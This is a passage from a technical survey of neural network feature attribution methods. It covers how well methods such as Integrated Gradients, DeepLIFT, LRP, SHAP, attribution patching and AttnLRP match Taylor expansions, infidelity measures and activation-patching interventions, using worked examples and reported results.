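Checking a method against a model requires some independent knowledge of what the model does. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) used models with a known additive structure, from which they derived the correct contributions. They tested popular explainers, including LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on altered inputs, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, but they did not test propagation rules. On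 thousands of synthetic tasks and several real ones, every explainer eventually gave features the wrong importance, especially when the model used interactions between features.

### Why the errors were so low

Gradient × input has zero fitting error because its formula is the method's own definition, so the test compared each score with itself. The first-order Taylor terms around a zero baseline would have been a real prediction, and their error in the study-room example would be 60%.

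The noisy baseline made the test easier for the other methods because it lies near the input, where a second-order expansion of a smooth network is most accurate. Common baselines such as a black image can be much further away. Deng and colleagues don't give the size of the noise in their description of the experiment, so we can't tell how much it helped. In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state their reference point because the choice affects which properties a method has and how it can fail.

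Deng and colleagues left out ReLU networks because the gradient jumps when a neuron switches on or off, which they expected to cause large measurement errors. In the running example, a baseline of $(1.9, 0.9)$ is in the same linear region as the input $(2, 1)$, so the expansion is exact and the fitting error for Integrated Gradients is zero. With a baseline of $(0, 1)$, $h_1$ is off and the gradient is $(1, 1)$. The formula then predicts $(2, 0)$, but Integrated Gradients returns $(4, 0)$, an error of 50%. Higher-order terms would not reduce this error, because they are all zero at this baseline.

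One way to include ReLU networks would be to smooth them first. *SmoothHess* (2023) estimates second-order interactions in smoothed versions of ReLU networks, including ResNet-18, an image classifier. With very little smoothing, however, the estimates either pick up noisy local behaviour or come out close to zero because the network is still almost piecewise linear. A fitting test based on such estimates would also apply to the smoothed network rather than the original.

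### Why propagation rules are missing

Deng and colleagues left the methods at the centre of the dispute (LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP) out of their 2023 experiment because their formulas for these methods "mainly explain layer-wise propagation rules". In 2020, they had tested DeepLIFT by computing the error for each layer and averaging the results.

An average over layers can be zero even if the final scores don't match the formula for the whole output. Consider a small smooth network that squares its sums:

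$$h = (x_1 + x_2)^2, \qquad y = (h + x_1)^2.$$

At $(1, 1)$, $h$ is 4 and $y$ is 25. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT Rescale divides the 25 in proportion to the two parts of the last sum, so $h$ gets 20 and $x_1$ gets 5. It then splits the 20 equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the final scores are $(15, 10)$.

These shares match the formula exactly at each of the two steps, so the layer-by-layer error is zero. But splitting each Taylor term of the whole output among the inputs in proportion to their degrees gives $(14.33, 10.67)$, the same scores as Integrated Gradients. The fitting error of the final scores is about 5%, larger than any error in the 2023 table.

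The gap arises because $h$ already contains $x_1$. DeepLIFT treats $h$ and $x_1$ as separate features when it divides the output between them, but part of their interaction is an effect of $x_1$ alone. Each additional layer can introduce more of these mismatches.

### Testing the final scores

A better test would compare a rule's final scores with the Taylor terms of the whole output. The following design is a suggestion, not a published experiment.

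1. Train networks with ten inputs and a smooth activation function such as tanh. Give some of them one hidden layer and others two or four.
2. Compute the independent effects and the Harsanyi dividends, using a baseline of zero instead of one close to the input. With ten inputs, this takes only 1,024 outputs and avoids cutting off a series.
3. Work out the scores that the formulas predict for the whole output. For Deep SHAP, these are equal shares of each interaction. For DeepLIFT Rescale, they are shares by degree, which Integrated Gradients supplies if the integration is fine enough.
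4. Run the propagation rules from the output to the inputs and compute the fitting error of the final scores.

The theorems about single neurons would explain the whole output well if the error stayed small as the networks became deeper, but only the step from one layer to the next if the error grew with depth.

The z⁺ and αβ rules are harder to test because their formulas distinguish between inputs that excite a neuron and inputs that inhibit it, and an input to a whole network can do both. One could instead test implementation invariance, for example by splitting one weighted sum into two steps and checking whether the scores change.

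The nearest published comparison is in *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023). They designed a network in which each hidden neuron is active only if all the inputs it depends on are present, so the neuron's value is an interaction effect. This lets the network compute exact Shapley values along with its prediction. Chen and colleagues compared these values with the scores of faster methods, including Deep SHAP, on three small datasets with 8 to 12 features. Because the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its inputs, this amounts to checking Deep SHAP's final scores against the effects of the whole output.

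| Dataset | Features | Error of Deep SHAP | Error of FastSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12 | 0.701 | 0.270 |
| Yeast | 8 | 1.311 | 0.467 |
| TV news | 10 | 0.758 | 0.526 |

FastSHAP trains a separate model to predict Shapley values instead of propagating anything through the network. It came closer to those values than Deep SHAP did on all three datasets, so equal shares at each neuron did not combine into equal shares of the output. But the errors are root mean squared errors in units of the output, and converting them into fitting errors requires knowing the size of the scores. The network is also unusual, and Deep SHAP may work poorly with its all-or-nothing neurons. Chen and colleagues did not test LRP or deep Taylor decomposition.

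The comparison with ShapNets, another type of network designed to compute its own Shapley values, supports the same conclusion. The shallow version was exact up to rounding on these three datasets, while the deep version had errors of 0.127 to 0.412.

Other papers on Shapley values also report that passing scores back through the layers loses accuracy. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepLIFT's scores as biased estimates of the whole model's Shapley values and attributes the bias to the chain rule and local approximations. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) calls backpropagation-based methods "fast but coarse" approximations and proposes a slower, more accurate method. These comparisons assume that interactions should be divided equally, so a rule that divides them by degree would show an error even if it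 followed its own formula perfectly.

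## Whether attributions predict how the output responds to changes

We can read an attribution as a set of predictions about how the model's output will change. If one feature scores 4 and another scores 1, removing the first should lower the output by 4, and removing both should lower it by 5. Researchers can test these predictions by removing the features from an input and running the model again. Unlike fitting error, which compares an attribution method with a formula for that method, these tests compare the method with the model.

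### Three measures

Ancona and colleagues introduced a property called sensitivity-n in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A method has this property if, for every set of n features, their scores add up to the drop in output when all n are set to zero. If n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. Occlusion has sensitivity-1 by construction, because it scores each feature by the drop in output when that feature alone is set to zero.

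A 2017 study tested whether the scores of any n features sum to the drop in output when those features are removed. None of the methods it compared has this property for every n on a nonlinear model, so the study measured how close each one comes. For values of n up to about 80% of the features, it took 100 random sets of n features, correlated their summed scores with the drops in output, and averaged the results over a thousand inputs. Occlusion did best when n was small, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew. The study recommends Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for larger sets.

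*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines faithfulness correlation in almost the same way. The user picks one set size and a baseline, such as zero or the average of the training data. There are usually too many sets to try all of them, so the user estimates the correlation from a random sample.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a mean squared error and allow any kind of random change. They call the result infidelity:

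$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\sum_i I_i \Phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

$I$ is the change subtracted from the input, and the average is over the changes the user chooses. $\Phi_i$ is feature $i$'s score per unit of change, so it is on the same scale as a gradient. Scores that describe whole contributions must first be divided by the feature's distance from the baseline. In the running example, this division changes the gradient × input scores from $(6, -1)$ to $(3, -1)$ and the z⁺ scores from $(4, 1)$ to $(2, 1)$.

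Infidelity penalises scores that have the wrong scale or are all shifted by a constant, but a correlation may not. Scores that are ten times too large get the same correlation as the correct ones. If all sets have the same size, adding a constant to every score also leaves the correlation unchanged, because every sum shifts by the same amount. For example, adding 4 to scores that range from −3 to 1 makes them all positive. The new scores imply that every feature raises the output, yet their correlation is the same as before.

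### Infidelity in the running example

Removing $x_1$, $x_2$ or both lowers the output by 4, −1 and 5, respectively. Gradient × input predicts 6, −1 and 5, so it is wrong only for $x_1$, by 2. With equal weight on the three removals, its infidelity is $4/3$. The z⁺ rule predicts 4, 1 and 5, so it is wrong only for $x_2$, also by 2. Its infidelity is therefore also $4/3$, even though the two methods give $x_2$ opposite signs. The Shapley value predicts 5, 0 and 5, which is wrong by 1 for each single removal, so its infidelity is $2/3$.

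No pair of scores can bring the infidelity to zero. Additive scores predict that removing both features lowers the output by the sum of the two separate drops, but the separate drops add up to 3 and the joint drop is 5. The sizes of the errors on the three removals must therefore total at least 2. Infidelity is smallest when each error has size $2/3$, which gives the scores $(14/3, -1/3)$ and an infidelity of $4/9$. The remaining error is due to the interaction effect of −2. These scores add up to $13/3$ instead of 5, so the scores that minimise infidelity here do not satisfy completeness.

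A similar limit applies to summaries of a whole model. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that if the features are independent, the best additive summary is a sum of one curve per feature, each showing the average prediction when that feature has a given value. This sum leaves out exactly the interactions between features. The result no longer holds when features depend on each other, as they usually do in real data. On 13 real datasets, other additive explanations did better than this sum in 48% of comparisons.

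Infidelity can heavily penalize attributions for their scale. Doubling the Shapley scores to $(10, 0)$ would raise their infidelity to 20.7, which is worse than the 14 for giving both features a score of zero. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) avoids this by multiplying each attribution map by the factor that minimizes its infidelity. In the running example, this rescaling would break the tie, giving gradient × input an infidelity of 0.56 and the z⁺ rule 1.30.

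### Choosing the changes chooses the winner

The equal weights above were arbitrary, so the next table gives results for other changes. In the last row, the change is random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, added to both features. Noise this small practically never moves the input out of its linear region.

| Changes tested | Gradient × input (6, −1) | z⁺ rule (4, 1) | Shapley value (5, 0) | Occlusion (4, −1) |
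|---|---|---|---|---|
| remove $x_1$, $x_2$ or both | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| remove $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| remove $x_1$ or both | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| add small noise | 0 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |

Each of the four methods has the lowest infidelity in at least one row. The z⁺ rule is perfect in the third row because that test never removes $x_2$ alone and so cannot detect that the rule gives $x_2$ the wrong sign.

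Yeh and colleagues prove the general pattern behind the table, which is that the optimal attribution depends on how the test changes the input. If the test removes one feature at a time, occlusion minimises infidelity. If it removes all features at once, any scores that satisfy completeness are optimal, however they divide the total. If it removes random sets of features, the Shapley value is optimal under a particular weighting that overwhelmingly favours removing all of them. If it changes one feature by a vanishingly small amount, the gradient is optimal.

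We can also compute the optimal scores for any other distribution of changes by least squares. Yeh and colleagues did this for the removal of square patches from images. Their scores had an infidelity of 0.04 on ImageNet, compared with 0.24 for Integrated Gradients, which was expected because they had minimised infidelity. More surprisingly, guided backpropagation also did better than Integrated Gradients, with an infidelity of 0.15, although its maps barely depend on the class being explained.

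They also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. They trained classifiers on pictures that showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, so that each classifier relied on only one half. Sixteen people then used attribution maps to guess which half it was. They were right 88% of the time with the scores that minimised infidelity, and 47% to 53% of the time with gradients, smoothed gradients and Integrated Gradients, where chance is 50%. But the scores that minimised infidelity came from removing one half of the picture at a time, which is the same comparison the participants had to make. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for matching the changes to the question than for low infidelity in general.

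### Why only the gradient is right for small changes

The gradient's perfect result in the last row is not a peculiarity of the example. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, prove that for differentiable classifiers, only the gradient has an error that vanishes faster than the size of the change. For scores $s_i$ per unit and a change $h$, they write the error as $e(h)$:

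$$f(x + h) = f(x) + \sum_i h_i s_i + e(h)$$

Potyka and colleagues require that $e(h)$ divided by the length of $h$ approaches zero as $h$ shrinks. Requiring only $e(h)$ to approach zero would be too weak, because this happens for any scores, as the actual and predicted changes both approach zero. The gradient $g$ meets the stronger condition by the definition of a derivative.

Now suppose some other scores $s$ meet it too. Change only feature $i$, by an amount $t$. The gradient predicts a change of $g_i t$ and the other scores predict $s_i t$. Both are predictions of the same output change, so the gap between them equals the gap between their errors:

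$$(g_i - s_i)\,t = e_s - e_g$$

Dividing by $t$ leaves a constant on the left, while the right side approaches zero. The constant must therefore be zero, so $s_i = g_i$ for every feature.

In the running example, raising $x_1$ by $t$ raises the output by $3t$, but the z⁺ scores, which are $(2, 1)$ per unit of input, predict a rise of $2t$. This is a third too low however small $t$ is. If the input instead moves from $(2, 1)$ to $(2 + 2t, 1 + t)$, the gradient and the z⁺ scores both correctly predict a rise of $5t$. Potyka and colleagues also state that the gradient's error becomes negligible next to that of any other method, but this is not true of changes like the second one, for which the two methods make the same prediction.

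The theorem guarantees nothing about large changes. Potyka and colleagues give the example of a classifier that applies the logistic function to $x^2$, as a detector of unusual values might. At $x = -0.5$ the probability is 0.56. Raising $x$ to 0 lowers it to 0.50, but raising $x$ to 1 increases it to 0.73. The gradient at −0.5 is negative, which matches the first change but not the second, and no single score could have the right sign for both. Potyka and colleagues suggest that higher-order Taylor terms could give stronger guarantees, but these would require more computation and scores for pairs of features.

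The theorem also doesn't specify how small a change must be. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that common local explanations are uninformative unless we can assume that the model is simple or robust. We have such information for the running example, where the nearest boundary of the linear region is 0.71 away from the input, so the gradient is exact for all shorter changes. Users rarely know this distance for a large network.

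Noise that looks small can still move an image far from where it started. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, measures infidelity with 50 random changes per image, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so this noise moves it a total distance of about 7.8. Many neurons may switch on or off over that distance, and the best attribution scores would then be a kind of average of the gradients around the image rather than the gradient at the image itself.

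Potyka and colleagues also compared attribution methods on logistic regression models, whose weights are known. On three datasets, the gradient ranked the features in the same order as the weights did, while SHAP's average rank correlation with the weights was between −0.07 and 0.27. They conclude that SHAP can be highly misleading on continuous data. But the comparison tests sensitivity, which SHAP isn't designed to measure, because it estimates contributions.

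### Attribution as local function approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight methods in a common form that includes this dependence on the chosen changes. Each method fits a linear model to the original model in some neighbourhood of the input and returns the linear model's weights as scores. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in the loss used to measure the fit. Some match the two models' outputs, and others match their slopes.

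| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise, shrinking to zero | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | slopes |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | whole input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Gradient × input | the same, with the number approaching 1 | slopes |
| LIME | random features set to zero, exponential weights | outputs |
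| KernelSHAP | random features set to zero, Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time | outputs |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression.

The framework does not cover guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT or the z⁺ rule. It covers the basic LRP rule for ReLU networks because the rule equals gradient × input there. The z⁺ rule's perfect result in one row of the infidelity table shows only that someone can find suitable changes afterwards, not that the rule fits a linear model to them.

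Han and colleagues prove that no explanation is best in every neighbourhood. If scores fit well in one neighbourhood, there is another where their worst error is at least as large as the best linear model's worst error over all inputs. The same effect appears in the running example, where the best scores miss each of the three removals by $2/3$, so any other pair must miss at least one by more. If the model being explained is itself linear, the bound is zero and the theorem is trivial.

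The proof constructs a neighbourhood to include an input on which the scores fail. That neighbourhood may not matter to anyone, so the theorem alone doesn't show that methods are equally good for a given purpose. But Han and colleagues found the same conflict with ordinary choices of neighbourhood. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country and changed the features that each method ranked lowest. When they set these features to zero, the prediction changed least for LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. When they added noise instead, it changed least for SmoothGrad and the gradient.

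Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that returns the model's weights when the model is linear. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so Han and colleagues recommend against using them unmodified on continuous data. This advice suits someone who wants to know the model's sensitivity to each feature rather than each feature's contribution to the output.

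They object more convincingly that tests that set features to zero measure the output at only two values of each feature. For example, $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero at both $x = 1$ and $x = 0$, so removing the feature changes nothing, although the output rises to 1 halfway between.

### Recent measurements

On large image classifiers, current methods predict the effect of removing pixels very poorly. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested 15 methods on three collections of photographs with two classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. These are some of the average faithfulness correlations:

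| Method | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, averaged over 16 random-noise baselines | 0.207 |
| Integrated Gradients, one random-noise baseline | 0.074 |
| Gradient × input | 0.067 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.056 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.024 |
| Guided backpropagation (ResNet-50 only) | 0.000 |
| Gradient | −0.008 |

The best correlation corresponds to only about 4% of the variation in the output changes. On Ancona and colleagues' smaller tasks, correlations came close to 1 for some set sizes.

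The choice of baseline accounts for part of the ranking. Kavak and Wachinger replaced removed pixels with the average colour of the training images, whereas Integrated Gradients with a black baseline predicts what happens when pixels turn black. Random noise centred on mid-grey is probably closer to the average colour. But a better colour match can't explain why averaging over 16 noise baselines instead of using one nearly tripled the correlation.

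Selbæk and Hammer tested the measures by deliberately damaging explanations and checking which measures detected the damage. Their explanations included curves that show how a feature's effect depends on its value. In one test they shuffled the effects among a feature's values, which preserves the size of the effects but destroys their connection to those values. Infidelity failed this test, probably because it depends heavily on the size of the scores. This might also help explain the good result for guided backpropagation in 2019, because when neither of two methods tracks the output changes, the one with smaller scores tends to have lower infidelity.

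Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace disagreements among faithfulness measures to three choices: which changes to make, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements. For instance, infidelity averages squared errors, while faithfulness correlation computes a correlation from the same kind of comparison. They prove that infidelity and two measures based on keeping or deleting the most important features can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

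In their view, the purpose of the explanation has to justify these choices. Their example is the notice a US lender must send a rejected applicant, giving the principal reasons for the decision. They examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons by average Shapley contribution, and found that the purpose and rules of the notice justified some of the bank's choices but left others open.

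## Taylor error inside language models, measured against real interventions

An image with some of its pixels removed is unlike anything the classifier saw in training, which makes a removal test hard to interpret. Language models allow a cleaner test because swapping two names in a sentence gives another natural sentence. Researchers can copy an activation from the model's run on one sentence into its run on the other, then compare the actual change in the output with a Taylor estimate.

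### Activation patching and attribution patching

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block of ordinary neurons. Suppose we want to know which heads help a model continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Activation patching runs the model on this prompt, replaces one head's activation with its value from a prompt in which the names are swapped, and lets the later layers recompute. If $M$ is the score for the correct name as a function of the activation $a$, and $\delta$ is the change in the activation, the true effect is

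$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a).$$

This takes a separate run for every component, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

This is the first-order Taylor term around the unpatched activation. It has the same form as gradient × input, with the change $\delta$ in place of the input.

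Each intervention changes only one component, so its true effect is what Deng and colleagues call an independent effect, with the unpatched run as the baseline. The test can therefore show how well a few Taylor terms capture independent effects, but not how to divide interactions between components.

### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching as a second-order term plus a remainder:

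$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $a$. If the Hessian changes smoothly between the two activations, the remainder $\Phi(\delta)$ is at most proportional to the cube of the length of $\delta$.

The Hessian $H$ of a large component has millions of entries, but the correction requires only its product with $\delta$. Differentiating $\nabla M \cdot \delta$ gives this Hessian-vector product and takes one additional backward pass. Adding half of $\delta^{\top} H \delta$ to $\hat{\Delta}$ removes the second-order error.

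Zhang and Wang also turn the correction into a warning sign. Their reliability score is the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

A score far below 1 suggests the estimate is accurate, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

When $\delta$ is large, dividing it into $K$ equal steps and applying the correction at each one shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$.

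Attention shows why this can be necessary. An attention head gives each token $i$ a matching score $z_i$, converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, and returns the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors $v_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

With two tokens, the weight of the first is an S-shaped function of $z_1 - z_2$. If this difference is −2, the weight is 0.12. The table shows how the weight changes when a patch raises the difference by 1, 4 or 6.

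| Change in the first token's weight | Raised by 1 | Raised by 4 | Raised by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True change | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| First-order estimate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Corrected in one step | 0.14 | 1.06 | 2.07 |
| Corrected in five steps | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Reliability score $\tilde{R}$ | 0.38 | 1.52 | 2.28 |

The one-step correction helps with the small change but makes the estimate much worse for the largest one, where it predicts a change of 2.07 although a weight can't change by more than 1. Five steps work well in all three cases.

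### How much error the correction removes

Zhang and Wang tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters on three tasks. One was the name task above. Another asked for a year later than a given one, and the third was to complete factual statements. For the last two, the contrasting prompt had a random token in one position. Their main measure, top-5 relative error, is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of the true effects. These are some of the results for attention heads:

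| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not feasible |
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% | not feasible |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
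| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not feasible |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | not feasible |

Here Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the path from one activation to the other, separately for each head. On Llama-3.1-8B, this would take about 25 days per task on one GPU.

On the name task, most of the error in Llama's first-order estimates was second-order. Pythia-410M's results resemble the last column of the softmax example, where the patch is so large that a single correction overshoots. The five-step version expands the output again at each point along the path, much as Integrated Gradients evaluates the gradient at many points, so its success supports following the function along a path more than relying on a single Taylor expansion.

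The errors on factual completion are harder to explain. If the output is smooth, both multi-step methods should converge to the true effect with enough steps. On Gemma-2-2B, however, they have almost the same error, about 40%, which suggests that both have nearly converged to something other than the measured effect. Increasing Integrated Gradients from 10 to 35 steps on Pythia-410M's name task also left the error at 18.47%. The remaining error may come from numerical precision, or from a mismatch between how the experiment computed the gradients and how it patched the activations. If so, we can learn little about higher-order Taylor terms from the 49% and 57% left in the two larger models.

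The top-5 measure also focuses on the hardest cases, the few heads with large effects, which are the ones researchers look for. For the typical attention head, attribution patching was already accurate, with median relative errors of 4% to 7% in four models, and the one-step correction reduced these to about 1%. In GPT-2, however, a head that detects repeated tokens had the seventh-largest effect on the name task, 0.765, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 would have given a user reason to check it.

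The score is a useful but imprecise filter. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

### Local curvature and the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes from the network's response downstream of the patched component, not from the curvature of the component itself. The second derivative of the final score was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using the activation function's second derivative as a correction produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

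For attention heads, the conclusion nearly follows from the setup. The patch replaces the head's output, so any nonlinearity between the patch and the final score must be downstream of the head.

For neurons, the evidence is weaker. Let $f(z)$ be a neuron's value when its sum is $z$, and $g$ the final score as a function of that value. The chain rule gives the second derivative of the score as

$$g''\,f'(z)^2 + g'\,f''(z).$$

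The local correction that Zhang and Wang describe, $\tfrac{1}{2} f''(z)\,\delta^2$, leaves out the factor $g'$, which determines how strongly and in which direction the neuron affects the score. Without $g'$, we should expect a poor match even if the activation function causes most of the error. Their results suggest that it often does. The median error in Pythia-410M was 35.2% when they patched neurons before the activation function and 4.3% when they patched them after it, although the rest of the network was the same. A correction that includes $g'$ would be a fairer test.

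Layer-wise propagation rules treat each nonlinearity separately, so if much of a neuron's error comes from its own activation function, a better rule for that function could remove much of it. Errors that depend on how several layers respond together are harder to correct this way.

### Learning the error from a few measurements

Measuring some errors directly can also improve the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small sample of components and use the errors they find to correct the estimates for the rest. This works if the errors have a pattern, and on a single prompt many of them have the same sign.

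Their method makes 256 exact measurements per layer, some on a representative sample of components and the rest on the components with the largest estimates. It then shifts every unmeasured component's estimate by the sample's median error. For Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time checking only the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because using the median error of the components with the largest estimates instead nearly doubled the average error on two of the three tasks.

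Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured some heads on earlier prompts and used their average errors to correct estimates of average effects on new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models without measurements on the new prompts. But on the name task, it increased the error by 52% in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. They had mostly measured each head on prompts where its estimate was large, so the recorded errors may not have been typical.

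They also tried learning the correction from estimates of the Hessian instead of exact measurements. On factual completion, this reduced the error by 46%, so a substantial part of the recurring error is second-order. The exact measurements did better, probably because they also include the higher-order terms. Neither version depends on a particular theory of attribution, since any estimator with repeatable errors could be corrected this way.

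### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

Attribution patching uses the model's true gradient, while LRP for transformers modifies it. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) developed the standard version of this LRP, now called CP-LRP, by looking for the layers where gradient × input fails to conserve relevance.

One such layer is normalisation, which subtracts the average of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. Inputs of 3 and 1 become 1 and −1, and so do inputs of 6 and 2. Because rescaling the inputs doesn't change the outputs, the gradient × input scores must add up to zero, however much relevance the layer receives from the one above. In practice, a small constant in the denominator lets a little relevance through. In attention heads, the total can be too large or too small because the attention weights depend on the same tokens they multiply.

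CP-LRP avoids both problems by treating the standard deviation and the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance of a head's output goes to the value vectors.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that this only stops relevance at the softmax and does not explain how the model chose its attention weights. AttnLRP's equal split gives the weights half of the relevance, which then passes back through the softmax:

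$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Big(R_{p_i} - p_i \sum_k R_{p_k}\Big)$$

Finally, it splits the relevance of each matching score equally between the two vectors that produced the score. The query vector comes from the token receiving information, and the key vector comes from the token that may supply it.

Achtibat and colleagues present this as deep Taylor decomposition, but the softmax rule expands around the actual matching scores, not a root point. They note in a footnote that this choice is equivalent to gradient × input, so the Taylor and gradient views give the same result for this step. The expansion also has a constant part, which absorbs relevance.

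Suppose a head attends to two tokens with equal matching scores and values of 4 and 0. Both weights are 0.5, so the output is 2. Adding the same number to both scores leaves the weights and the output unchanged. To show what each method captures, the table gives the two tokens' attributions at three levels of the scores, along with the results of leave-one-out, which is occlusion with whole tokens removed.

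| Method | Both scores 0 | Both scores 5 | Both scores 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1, 0 | 2.25, −1.25 | 13.5, −12.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 2, −2 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |

Removing the second token raises the output to 4 because all the attention then goes to the first. CP-LRP can't represent this effect because it freezes the attention weights. AttnLRP can, and with attention scores of 5 it comes fairly close to leave-one-out. But its attributions change when the same amount is added to every score, even though the output doesn't. They also add up to 1 instead of 2, because the softmax step loses the half of the relevance that went to the attention weights.

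*Revisiting LRP* (2025) raises a different objection to both methods. Existing LRP rules for transformers assign no relevance to the encoding of each token's position, so they lose part of the total relevance.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

You et al. trained BERT, a 12-layer language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using short texts from SST and longer reviews from IMDB. They compared the two methods by correlating each one's attributions with leave-one-out scores.

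| Method | Correlation on SST | Correlation on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the rest of the network.

CP-LRP did much better than AttnLRP on SST but about the same on IMDB. You et al. suggest that features in longer texts are more strongly correlated. If ten phrases in a review express the same opinion, removing one may hardly change the output, so leave-one-out gives each a low score.

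To locate the difference, they replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in only some layers. Agreement with leave-one-out improved most when they changed the middle and later layers. In earlier layers, AttnLRP's treatment was sometimes better. These results support their view that the softmax rule causes much of the error. They point out that when matching scores are large but similar, the slopes at those scores poorly predict the effect of removing a token.

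The ranking depends on the test, however. When they removed many tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better on SST, and CP-LRP did slightly better on IMDB. Achtibat and colleagues had found AttnLRP more faithful than earlier methods on larger models, including LLaMA 2, so tests on BERT alone can't show which version suits current language models.

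These results count against preferring a rule because it has a Taylor derivation. The derivation covers more of the network for AttnLRP than for CP-LRP, yet AttnLRP predicted the effects of removing single tokens no better on IMDB and much worse on SST. Implementation invariance is not a sufficient reason to prefer a rule either. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores on the linear-attention networks that differ only in the order of multiplication, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. For AttnLRP, the correlations were close to zero in both orders.

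### Relevance patching

LRP can also estimate the effects of patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with $\rho$, the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance, so the estimate is $\rho \cdot \delta$. Like attribution patching, this relevance patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

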